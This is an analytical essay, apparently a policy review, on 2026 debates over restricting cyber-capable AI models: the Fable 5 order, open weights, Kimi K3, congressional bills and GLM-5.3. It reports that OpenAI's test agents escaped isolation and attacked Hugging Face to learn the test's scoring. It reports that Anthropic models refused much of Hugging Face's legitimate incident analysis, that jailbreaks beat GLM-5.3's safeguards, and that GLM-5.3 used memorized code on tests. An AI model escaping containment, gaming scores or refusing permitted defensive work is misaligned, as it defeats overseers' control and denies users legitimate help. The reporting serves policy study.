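On 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, asked the government to lift the order. SC Media counted 126 signatures, including those of at least 26 current and former heads of corporate security. The signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They said Amazon had only got Fable 5 to review code for security, which defenders need AI to do, and that GPT-5.5 and Kimi could do it too. They wanted any restrictions to be based on scientific evidence and a democratic process, and to go no further than public safety required.

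In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said that Fable 5 could write a proof of concept, a demonstration that a flaw is real, but that only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into complete attacks without human help. This supports releasing Fable 5 better than it supports the claim that Mythos was nothing special.

Zack Korman, a co-founder of the AI security company Embroidery, made a similar complaint. He said the letter's statements contradicted each other, and that most defenders could not use Mythos's abilities anyway because Anthropic restricted them. The signatories had also mocked Fable 5's filters as so strict that they were a joke among security professionals, and losing a model that refuses most security work does defenders little harm.

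The signatories' argument was stronger for Amazon's example than for the frontier as a whole. In July the British and American governments' AI testing bodies examined Kimi K3, a newer and stronger Chinese open-weight model. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that it failed to achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 browser flaws, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, succeeded on about 20. A limit on American models could therefore still delay complete exploits, at least for a few more weeks.

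The order did modest harm to defenders. The American organisations on Lutnick's list lost access to Mythos 5 for 14 days, which was 5–8% of their head start if open models trail the frontier by six to nine months, as Nathan Lambert estimates. Foreign partners lost more. If the order had lasted until autumn, the signatories' warning would have been much more convincing.

### Power and resilience

*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a foreign policy think tank in Washington, objects to restrictions by both companies and governments. It argues that each limit leaves the most capable models with a few firms and agencies, which also decide whose questions get a full answer. The paper accepts that holding back Mythos at first may have been right, but warns that less scrupulous companies or officials could use the precedent to control who benefits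 from AI.

Anthropic's history with the administration gave grounds for this worry. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Nobody has shown that the June order was a punishment. But Lutnick did not have to publish a standard or show that he had applied it to anyone else, so outsiders could not have told a punishment from an honest precaution. The blog post *Are frontier models really too dangerous* also raises the possibility that officials who can delay a release could press a developer to change how its model describes politically sensitive subjects.

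The government has another interest in restricting access. Three days after the executive order, Trump signed a memorandum directing the security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. An agency that uses a model in its operations gains when others cannot use it, much as a company gains when it withholds a model but keeps using it.

The Stimson Center's second argument is that money and attention spent on keeping attackers away from one model do nothing for a hospital that has not installed last year's patches, and that similar models will arrive anyway. In principle, a government can both restrict a model and strengthen defenses. The June executive order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches, and told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools.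 But the administration had proposed cutting $700 million from its civilian cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse, had not specifically requested any money for it. This evidence suggests that the trade-off was a political choice, and that the government was giving resilience lower priority.

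### Rules that nobody outside can read

RUSI, a British defence think tank, worries more about how governments get access to models than about their wanting it. Once officials treat a model as a matter of national security, a small group decides who may use it, and the usual expectations of debate and disclosure no longer apply. RUSI's main example is the executive order's classified threshold. A developer can ask whether its model is above the threshold, but outsiders cannot see where it is set or argue that it should be set elsewhere.

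The European Union also claims a right to examine models, but its AI Office can demand documents and carry out evaluations under published articles of the EU's AI Act. RUSI considers this contrast the central issue.

A fair reply to RUSI is that if the NSA published its tests, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers might learn which weaknesses worry the agency most. That is a reason to hide the test questions, but not the level of ability that triggers a review, how long officials have to respond, or how to appeal.

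Secrecy also weakens the companies. Without a shared standard, each negotiates alone, and a company that has just been called a supply-chain risk is in no position to refuse. RUSI thinks some may not want to refuse, since early dealings with the security agencies can bring contracts and keep rivals out. *Fable's Return and Fallout* likewise warns that large developers could capture the process until only a few models get through.

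### Allies without access

Lutnick's order made no exception for allies. The EU's cybersecurity agency lost access along with everyone else, and Brussels raised the matter with the White House (The Next Web, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*, 2026). Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder. Many Europeans spoke of a "kill switch", and politicians who agree on little else, from Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France to Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, called for AI that Europe controls itself (Shamir, *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, 2026).

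An analysis published by the privacy association IAPP disputes that phrase because Americans lost the models too, and export control was probably just the only legal tool available. This is a more plausible account of the government's motives than a plot against Europe, but it would be little comfort to a foreign electricity company that had built its defences around Mythos 5. The partial return of access on 26 June also covered only organisations in the United States, so allies were in fact worse off for a few days.

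Most countries can't realistically respond by building their own frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, note that the cost of building a leading model at least doubles each year, and perhaps grows 3.5 times, and that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power. A country that could just afford a frontier model today would need 8 to 43 times as much money three years from now. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries take cheaper precautions, such as negotiating guaranteed access, running models on computers in their own country, pooling resources with neighbours and keeping open-weight models in reserve.

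Many of those open-weight models are Chinese. RUSI points out that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. If the US government cuts off its allies to keep a capability from China, they may therefore turn to Chinese developers, whose models Washington cannot switch off or monitor. Washington could reduce that risk by promising allies notice and a hearing before any future cut-off, with an exception that lets it act quickly in a real emergency.

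### Proposals before Congress

The Congressional Research Service, which advises legislators, noted in July that because the review is voluntary, a major developer could decline to take part. It added that the definition of a covered model might be too narrow and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It described Congress's choice as either continuing with voluntary cooperation or requiring tests before release.

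By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals for compulsory rules, which Transformer described that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None had become law. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | How far the government's power would go |
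|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | It could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and the government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

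Any of these would give the government a firmer legal footing than Lutnick had in June, but they differ in how well they would have prevented the other problems. Under the MONITOR Act, officials would have had to approve Fable 5 before 9 June, so a dispute over its safeguards need not have interrupted anyone's work. But a slow or hostile regulator could hold back every advanced model by not deciding. The FRONTIER Act avoids a general approval requirement, but without binding standards a developer might again not learn what officials object to until they act.

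The SAFE AI Act would regulate companies' internal work most closely. Evaluators on the premises could see how a developer uses a model it has not released. Neither Anthropic's access rules nor the June order covered such use. Developers would also be liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders. But most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. At the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated, matching a given model would by then take about a fifteenth of the computing power, and more of the developers able to do so would be outside the reach of American law.

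## The open-weights letter and the split in Silicon Valley, July 2026

American law could do little about a strong model developed abroad. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model nearly as good as the best closed ones. By early August more than 200 companies had signed a letter supporting open weights, over 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed another asking for ways to slow development, and the heads of several leading AI companies had published rival plans. These documents give some idea of how common support for restriction is in Silicon Valley. They also show that many people who seem to be on one side partly agree with the other.

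### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

Moonshot AI acknowledged in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Press reports that K3 beat both on coding tests were only partly right, since it led both on just two of eight tests in Moonshot's own results. But Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, 30% of Fable 5's price. It published the weights on 27 July, as Lv reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026).

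Few people who downloaded K3 could run it. At about four bits each, its 2.8 trillion weights take up roughly 1.4 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. A small company would normally rent K3 from a cloud provider. Officials who wanted to keep American businesses from using the model could therefore pressure American cloud companies, though this would not stop anyone abroad.

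According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department had already discussed putting several Chinese AI developers on a trade blacklist in 2025. The White House had also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Other officials, who feared stifling innovation, stopped both plans, but some of them had since left, and officials reconsidered restrictions because of K3. The Decoder, citing the *New York Times*, reported that senior officials debated sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, then backed off for the time being after Silicon Valley objected.

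A White House official called reports of a ban "baseless speculation" and said nobody had seriously discussed a blanket ban, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. That denial does not rule out the narrower measures in the *Times* report.

Many people in the industry blamed OpenAI and Anthropic. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, wrote on 19 July that the leading closed companies wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". A source close to the administration told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies proposed banning open-source models every three to five months. The source's account is weak evidence that either company asked for a ban, because the source was anonymous and did not separate the companies from their allies. Both companies had warned Washington about strong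 Chinese open models, which is different from asking for a ban. Anthropic denies ever advocating one, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing".

### Distillation

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model and of training K3 on Nvidia servers that US rules barred it from having. To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, records the answers and trains another model to give similar ones, benefiting from work that someone else paid for. American companies regard Chinese models made this way as essentially stolen goods, according to Albergotti's *Washington confronts China’s open-source models* (2026). Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) reported that the White House had already promised in April to help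 American developers detect unauthorised extraction.

Moonshot had not responded when The Next Web reported the accusation. The timing gives some reason to doubt it. Fable 5 was on sale for three days in June and again from 1 July, so the public had access to it for only about 18 days before K3's launch. Moonshot could have used Fable in the last stage of training, or distilled older Claude models, but it could hardly have built all of K3 from Fable's answers. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) notes that outsiders disagree about the evidence.

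Distillation is also an ordinary technique that developers use to make small, cheap versions of their own large models, and nobody objects to that. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's wishes. Meta signed the July letter, which defends distillation as part of a long tradition of building on earlier technology, but its licence for Llama 2 had forbidden users to train other language models on Llama's output.

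### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the same month, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their safeguards and isolated the system they ran on. The models escaped to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the platform where many developers share open models. OpenAI (2026) first said that the models were looking for the solutions to the test. In August, after an investigation, the evaluator METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that they seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored.

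Hugging Face used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruders. It began with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Its staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, and finished the job in hours, when it would usually take days. Because they ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers, they did not send the stolen passwords in the records outside the company.

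Supporters of open weights emphasized this. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said that AI safety would be solved "in the open", with broad access for every defender. On 27 July Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 25 companies that wanted regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*.

People worried about open weights could point to the same events. The models had shown what they could do without safeguards. OpenAI could deactivate and encrypt the unreleased one afterwards, which nobody could do to a model whose weights were public. Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, said that a victim also benefits from having a responsible company to turn to, as Hugging Face did.

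Hugging Face drew a more modest lesson, advising defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines. It said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for vetted defenders, where it would face fewer refusals but still have to send sensitive records to another company. GLM-5.2 was well behind the frontier, so the episode supports having good open models more than it supports publishing the strongest ones. A ban on open weights would not have prevented the attack, which began inside a company testing closed models.

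### The letter of 24 July

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share the letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", as Lichtenberg reported in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (2026). The first version had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, and by 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed. The letter opposes premature restrictions on open models of any origin and never mentions China or K3.

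The open-weights letter's economic argument is that startups, universities and public bodies can build on a downloaded model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. Many already do, and a letter published by Senator Cotton's office cites one estimate that nearly 80% of American startups build applications on Chinese models. The open-weights letter's signatories also advise organisations to save frontier models for the hardest problems and use smaller ones for everything else. If businesses took this advice, a limit on only the few most dangerous models would preserve most of the economic benefit.

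The signatories expect open weights to strengthen competition among model developers, chip makers and cloud companies. This is plausible for model developers, since K3 undercut Fable 5 on price within weeks, but less clear for the other two. Tim Scott, whose Truthout essay criticises both of July's letters, points out that people who download a model still depend on Nvidia's chips and on the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. He counts all four companies among the signatories.

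The claim that open weights give customers more control is well supported. A company with its own copy of a model can keep using it if the developer raises prices, goes bankrupt or receives an order like the one that took Fable 5 offline in June. But this protection exists only because nobody can recall the model, which also protects an attacker who has a copy. The signatories concede this, writing that altered versions "are difficult to trace or reverse".

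On security, the signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as their attackers'. This is a good reason to give defenders access, but a company can do that by vetting them, without publishing the weights. To justify open release, the signatories would also have to show that vetting leaves out too many defenders, or that open models help defenders more than attackers, which critics dispute. The letter discusses only cyberattacks here and does not mention biological weapons, where defence is slowest.

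They also argue that relying only on closed models is unsafe, because those models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The escape of OpenAI's agents supports this, although Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Still, the failures of closed models do not show that open ones are safer. Outside researchers can study an open model more thoroughly, but anyone who prefers a faulty version can keep using it.

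The signatories also ask the government to give startups and researchers computing power, to pay for shared data and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions". They do not explain when a restriction would stop being premature. They want protections based on "real and demonstrated harms", which could mean waiting for an attack or acting on a danger demonstrated in a laboratory. This vagueness probably helped the letter attract such different companies.

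The newly formed Little Tech Association made a narrower request in letters to President Trump and other officials. Almost 200 companies asked for "continued access for U.S. builders to open models already available worldwide", according to HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*. They preferred targeted safeguards to a broad ban. Suhail Doshi, a founder who belongs to the association, predicted that a ban would immediately put hundreds of companies out of business.

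Doshi has an interest in the outcome, but the prices make the worry understandable. A startup that spends 20% of its revenue on K3 would spend about 67% on the same number of tokens from Fable 5. Some startups could switch to a Western open model, though Axios described the powerful American ones as limited.

### Amodei's reply

Anthropic did not sign the letter of 24 July. Three days later Dario Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a "public good" and agreed that they widen access, give customers control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He opposed a ban on Chinese models, writing that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so a ban would protect companies like his from competition without stopping the people he feared.

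He also agreed with the signatories that targeted legal and commercial measures were the right response to distillation, but it alarmed him much more than it did them. He wanted the government to deter large-scale distillation because it let China get around its shortage of chips. He disagreed with them most sharply about safety, because he thought open weights were at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. He wanted compulsory tests of capable models, open or closed, to settle the question.

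Amodei had already proposed an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that independent testers found too dangerous. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed something similar on 14 July. He wanted a standards body like the one that regulates American stockbrokers, funded mostly by developers and overseen by the federal government. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before being offered in the United States.

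### Would a compulsory test ban some open models?

Both proposals formally treat open and closed models alike, but the same test could have very different results for each. Under the policy framework in Anthropic (2026), a regulator could act if a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe "even taking active safeguards into account". A closed model's developer can count filters and monitoring that users cannot switch off, while an open model's developer can count only protections that still work after someone downloads and alters the model.

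Anthropic trusted Fable 5's filters enough to sell it to the public, although it has the same underlying model as Mythos 5. If another company published the weights of an equally capable model, anyone could run it without such filters. A regulator that considered Mythos 5 too dangerous for the public would have to block the open model but could approve Fable 5.

Compulsory testing would therefore ban developers from publishing the weights of models above the danger line, at least until they find safeguards that users cannot remove. Amodei mentions modular training methods as a promising area of research, and removing dangerous material from the training data might also help. If neither works well enough, open models would have to stay below a fixed level of danger while closed ones kept improving, and the gap between them would widen. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American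 AI leadership* (2026) warns more generally that American rules penalising open-weight models would favour closed ones and cede leadership in open models to other countries.

An unequal result can be fair, because the risks may be unequal too. But a regulator would also have to count the ways closed models fail, such as theft and jailbreaks, or it would credit their developers with safeguards that do not work.

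The two plans differ over whom they cover. Anthropic's applies to developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. This exempts universities and most startups, but it would also exempt a small company that cheaply produced a dangerous model, perhaps by distillation. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capability may make sense later. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes using test scores from the start to decide which models are covered, regardless of where they were made.

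Neither plan would stop an attacker from downloading an untested model published by a foreign developer. Amodei objected that a ban would bind only law-abiding American businesses, but the same objection applies to a testing requirement imposed only in the United States. He acknowledged that testing would have to be global and include China.

Sacks rejected compulsory tests altogether. He called the proposed agency "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted delays that Chinese developers would not face (Fortune, 2026).

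### Zuckerberg and Altman

Mark Zuckerberg gave the clearest argument for spreading access. In a *Wall Street Journal* article of 28 July, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), he called a balance of power "the foundation of safety". He thought broad access could deal with many dangers, including cyberattacks, but for biological risks he wanted governments and other institutions to coordinate on responsible deployment. A year earlier he had written that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, 2025).

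In August Meta released new open-weight models designed to run on a laptop, as Nolan reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026). Publishing small models does not show whether Meta would also publish its most capable ones.

Sam Altman supported both camps. OpenAI signed the open-weights letter, and he said its researchers had helped shape "Pacing the Frontier", the employees' petition of 28 July. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he also proposed an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models as leverage. These positions are compatible if OpenAI wants open models below the frontier and controls on frontier models, which is how it runs its own business.

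### Who stands to gain

Forlini (2026) argued in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that everyone speaking against a ban had a business reason to do so. Companies that favour limits also have business reasons for their position.

| Group | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Against a ban, for compulsory tests | Cheap open models threaten its prices as it prepares to sell shares |
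| OpenAI | Signed the letter, also supports controls at the frontier | Faces the same threat, but may fear officials deciding which models it can sell |
| Google | Signed, while Hassabis proposed tests | Sells closed models and also rents out computing power |
| Nvidia | Promoted the letter | More models mean more chip buyers, and less dependence on big customers designing their own chips |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Signed | Can rent out computers for anyone's model |
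| Startups and their investors | Signed, and oppose cutting off Chinese models | Want cheaper models and more bargaining power |
| Hugging Face | Signed | Runs a platform for sharing models |

Academics have an interest too. Artzi calls open models a lifeline for university research, including his own.

Critics usually accuse Anthropic, OpenAI and Google of regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. These companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated approval process, while a startup would have to build all this. Exempting small developers would remove much of that burden, but a regulator could still come to depend on the largest companies for money and expertise. Hassabis wants a board with an independent majority, and Anthropic suggests assigning evaluators at random in important cases so that companies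 cannot pick lenient ones.

### What self-interest can prove

A speaker's motive is a reason to check a claim and can suggest what the speaker has left out, but it cannot show that the claim is false. Even if Nvidia would profit from open weights and Anthropic from limits on them, at least one of them may still be right about the danger.

A warning about publishing a model can deserve more weight when it comes from a company that profits from openness than from one that profits from limits. To use invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that publishing a certain model would be dangerous. If a company that profits from limits would warn about it 90% of the time when the danger was real and 60% of the time when it was not, its warning should raise the reader's estimate only to 60%. If a company that profits from openness would give the same warning 50% of the time when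 the danger was real and 5% of the time when it was not, its warning should raise the estimate to about 91%.

Statements that go against the speaker's own interests therefore deserve particular attention. The letter's signatories conceded that nobody can recall open weights once they are released. Hugging Face defended safeguards that had just obstructed its own investigation, and Amodei opposed a ban that would have helped his company sell more.

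Commercial interest is also an imperfect predictor of the positions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell closed models, yet two of them signed the letter. Amodei worked on GPT-2 when OpenAI withheld it in 2019, before Anthropic existed, so his caution predates the business that now benefits from it. That makes his caution more likely to be sincere, though he could still be wrong.

### Critics of both camps

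Scott thinks the two July letters would have the same result. Open weights would spread AI through workplaces and public services, while a few companies kept the data centres and helped to write the rules for frontier models. He asks who owns the technology, how governments use it for surveillance and war, and what happens to the poorly paid workers who label data and moderate content. He thinks neither publishing weights nor slowing development would give those workers or the public a say.

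Artzi complains that self-interest has kept the debate shallow. Volunteers can write open-source software mainly by giving their time, but someone has to pay for the chips and electricity needed to train a model. If open developers rely on distillation, closed companies are paying part of that cost. If the Chinese state subsidises them, as Artzi thinks likely, the supply of free models depends partly on Beijing's industrial policy.

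Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, wanted governments to arrange a pause in developing advanced AI instead, according to Fortune (2026). He considers stopping companies from building the next model more important than choosing who may use it.

### Who holds the restriction view

A company's signature does not show what its employees think. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counts 1,324 signatories to "Pacing the Frontier". They signed as individuals, but the list does not show how many of their colleagues disagreed. The petition concerns the speed of development, so a person could support it while favouring open weights for existing models.

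General public polls do not settle the question either. In a Pew poll mentioned by the Washington Examiner, more than half of American adults said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. Someone with that worry might want the strongest models kept from the public, or might distrust the few companies that would then control them.

The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind clearly believe that some models are too dangerous for general release. All three want outside scrutiny before release and a body able to limit access. Zuckerberg partly agrees when it comes to biology. Officials who wanted to blacklist Chinese developers may only appear to agree, because a rule based on where a model was made would leave an equally dangerous American model on sale.

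Many of the letter's signatories are less opposed to restriction than they appear. Eight of the eleven outside companies and organisations that launched Project Glasswing with Anthropic signed the letter after accepting early access to a model that the public could not use. The signatories opposed limits on open models as a category, but they did not argue in the letter that a developer should publish a model after tests had shown that it could help someone build a biological weapon.

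## GLM-5.3: a withheld capability becomes freely available, August–October 2026

On 14 August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model that could write complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public in April. Two weeks later anyone could download GLM-5.3's weights. People who had argued for months about the consequences of withholding or releasing such a dangerous ability could start comparing their forecasts with events.

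The comparison is rough because by August defenders had had more than four months' warning, the best closed models had improved, and attackers don't publish what they do.

### Two weeks' delay

Z.ai, founded in Beijing in 2019 by researchers from Tsinghua University, released GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, on 16 June. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rated it as probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that security researchers were already worried that the model made hacking abilities much cheaper.

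Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further in simulated workspaces, including some that rewarded it for finding software flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model's ability to exploit flaws then grew more than Z.ai had intended, and the company wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber capability had "developed faster than we expected". By Z.ai's own measurements, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours on a test of building exploits, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2 (KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026)).

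This supports Kapoor's point that people can improve a finished model without a large training run. GLM-5.2's weights had been public for two months, so another skilled group with enough computing power could have tried the same thing. Testing an open-weight model at release may therefore miss abilities that someone adds later.

Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments during that time. The company presented GLM-5.3 as "an open shield" for defenders and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. It claimed that its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, though only 53 were public at the time (news.baeke.info (2026)). Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control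 how people used or altered the model once the weights were released.

Zhipu published the GLM-5.3 weights on 28 August. The licence lets people alter the model and use it commercially. Organisations must pass a security review only if they have annual revenue above $10 billion and want to offer the model to others as a service, according to 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). KIberblick called the hardware requirements brutal, with a minimum of 217 gigabytes, but a criminal group could buy or rent suitable machines.

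The delay lengthened the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of a free equivalent from 129 days to 143, which is long enough to repair some flaws but not most of the world's software. A delay also isn't proof of caution, because exclusive access can earn money as well as allow time for testing. Lambert's co-host Florian Brand said in the podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026) that developers increasingly keep a few weeks of exclusive access before releasing weights. Moonshot AI was doing so with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October.

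### How far open models trail

A few weeks before GLM-5.3 appeared, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of the gap, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out what a program does without its source code, and allowed five attempts at each. It also had them attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack took 32 steps, which AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours.

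For each open-weight model, AISI looked for the closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases. The table adds CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's for GLM-5.3.

| Tester and test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
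| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, several tests combined | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Anthropic, complete exploits | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview | Almost 5 months |

AISI's overall estimate was 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It had less confidence in the results of the simulated attacks, because it used fewer of them and could not always tell why a model got stuck. The simulated networks also had no staff defending them and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeded there could not necessarily break into a well-defended company. But AISI did little to get the best performance out of the open models, and thought it had probably underestimated them slightly.

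Open models were also cheaper. One attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts help if success is partly luck, but not if the cheaper model always fails at the same step.

AISI warned that its estimate could not predict how soon open models would match the sudden jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. In July, it looked as if this might take some time. Kimi K3 had failed to produce a complete exploit for any of 41 browser flaws. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that the model completed an average of 17 of the simulated network's 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. GLM-5.3's weights came out five weeks later.

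### Fifty exploits against fifty-six

On 17 September CAISI published an assessment that called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic's researchers cited it twelve days later in their own comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 produced 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts and Mythos Preview produced 56.

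The total fits ten attempts at each of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, the test that Kimi K3 had failed. All 41 are in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. For each flaw, a model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. A complete exploit lets an attacker run any code they choose. ExploitBench therefore measures how well a model can exploit a flaw that someone else has already found.

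GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12.2% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 13.7%. If the models were equally good and every attempt were independent, a difference at least this large would occur by chance more than half the time. The 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview's advantage runs from about −3 to +6 percentage points. Repeated attempts at one flaw also tend to succeed or fail together, so 410 attempts provide less evidence than attempts at 410 different flaws would.

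The difference is therefore not meaningful, although this doesn't prove the models are equal. Mythos Preview could still be 50% more successful than GLM-5.3, or somewhat less successful. Their scores on ExploitBench, which gives partial credit for progress towards an exploit, are also close. CAISI gave Mythos Preview 57.2%, and Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 54.4%. CAISI and Z.ai used somewhat different methods, since CAISI's score for GLM-5.2 was three points lower than Z.ai's.

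GLM-5.3 had caught up with the leading models of April, but better ones had since appeared. In Z.ai's own table, Mythos 5 scored 78.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5%.

Other tests suggest a longer lag. The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen attack scenarios based on real incidents, each with several interdependent stages. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model completed three at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, so the lag here may have been about eight months.

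Irregular also found a reason to distrust scores for finding flaws. Its researchers planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had recalled the original code from its training, which gave it a clue to what had changed. It still reproduced code from memory when told not to. Closed models have also memorized open-source code, so this weakens claims about how well any model finds new flaws more than it weakens comparisons between models.

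By these measurements, the adaptation buffer lasted almost five months from Anthropic's announcement, or about six from February, when the company began using an early version of Mythos Preview. In June Anthropic had expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. The first free one appeared less than three months later. Repairs took longer, and by early November maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported.

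### Who gains more

Anthropic's simulated attackers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64–100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against the Claude models it tested. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious people, though they accepted that it could also help defenders. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had similarly warned three days after the announcement that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Anthropic and OpenAI sell competing models, but AISI, which does not, also describes releasing dangerous open models as an irreversible risk.

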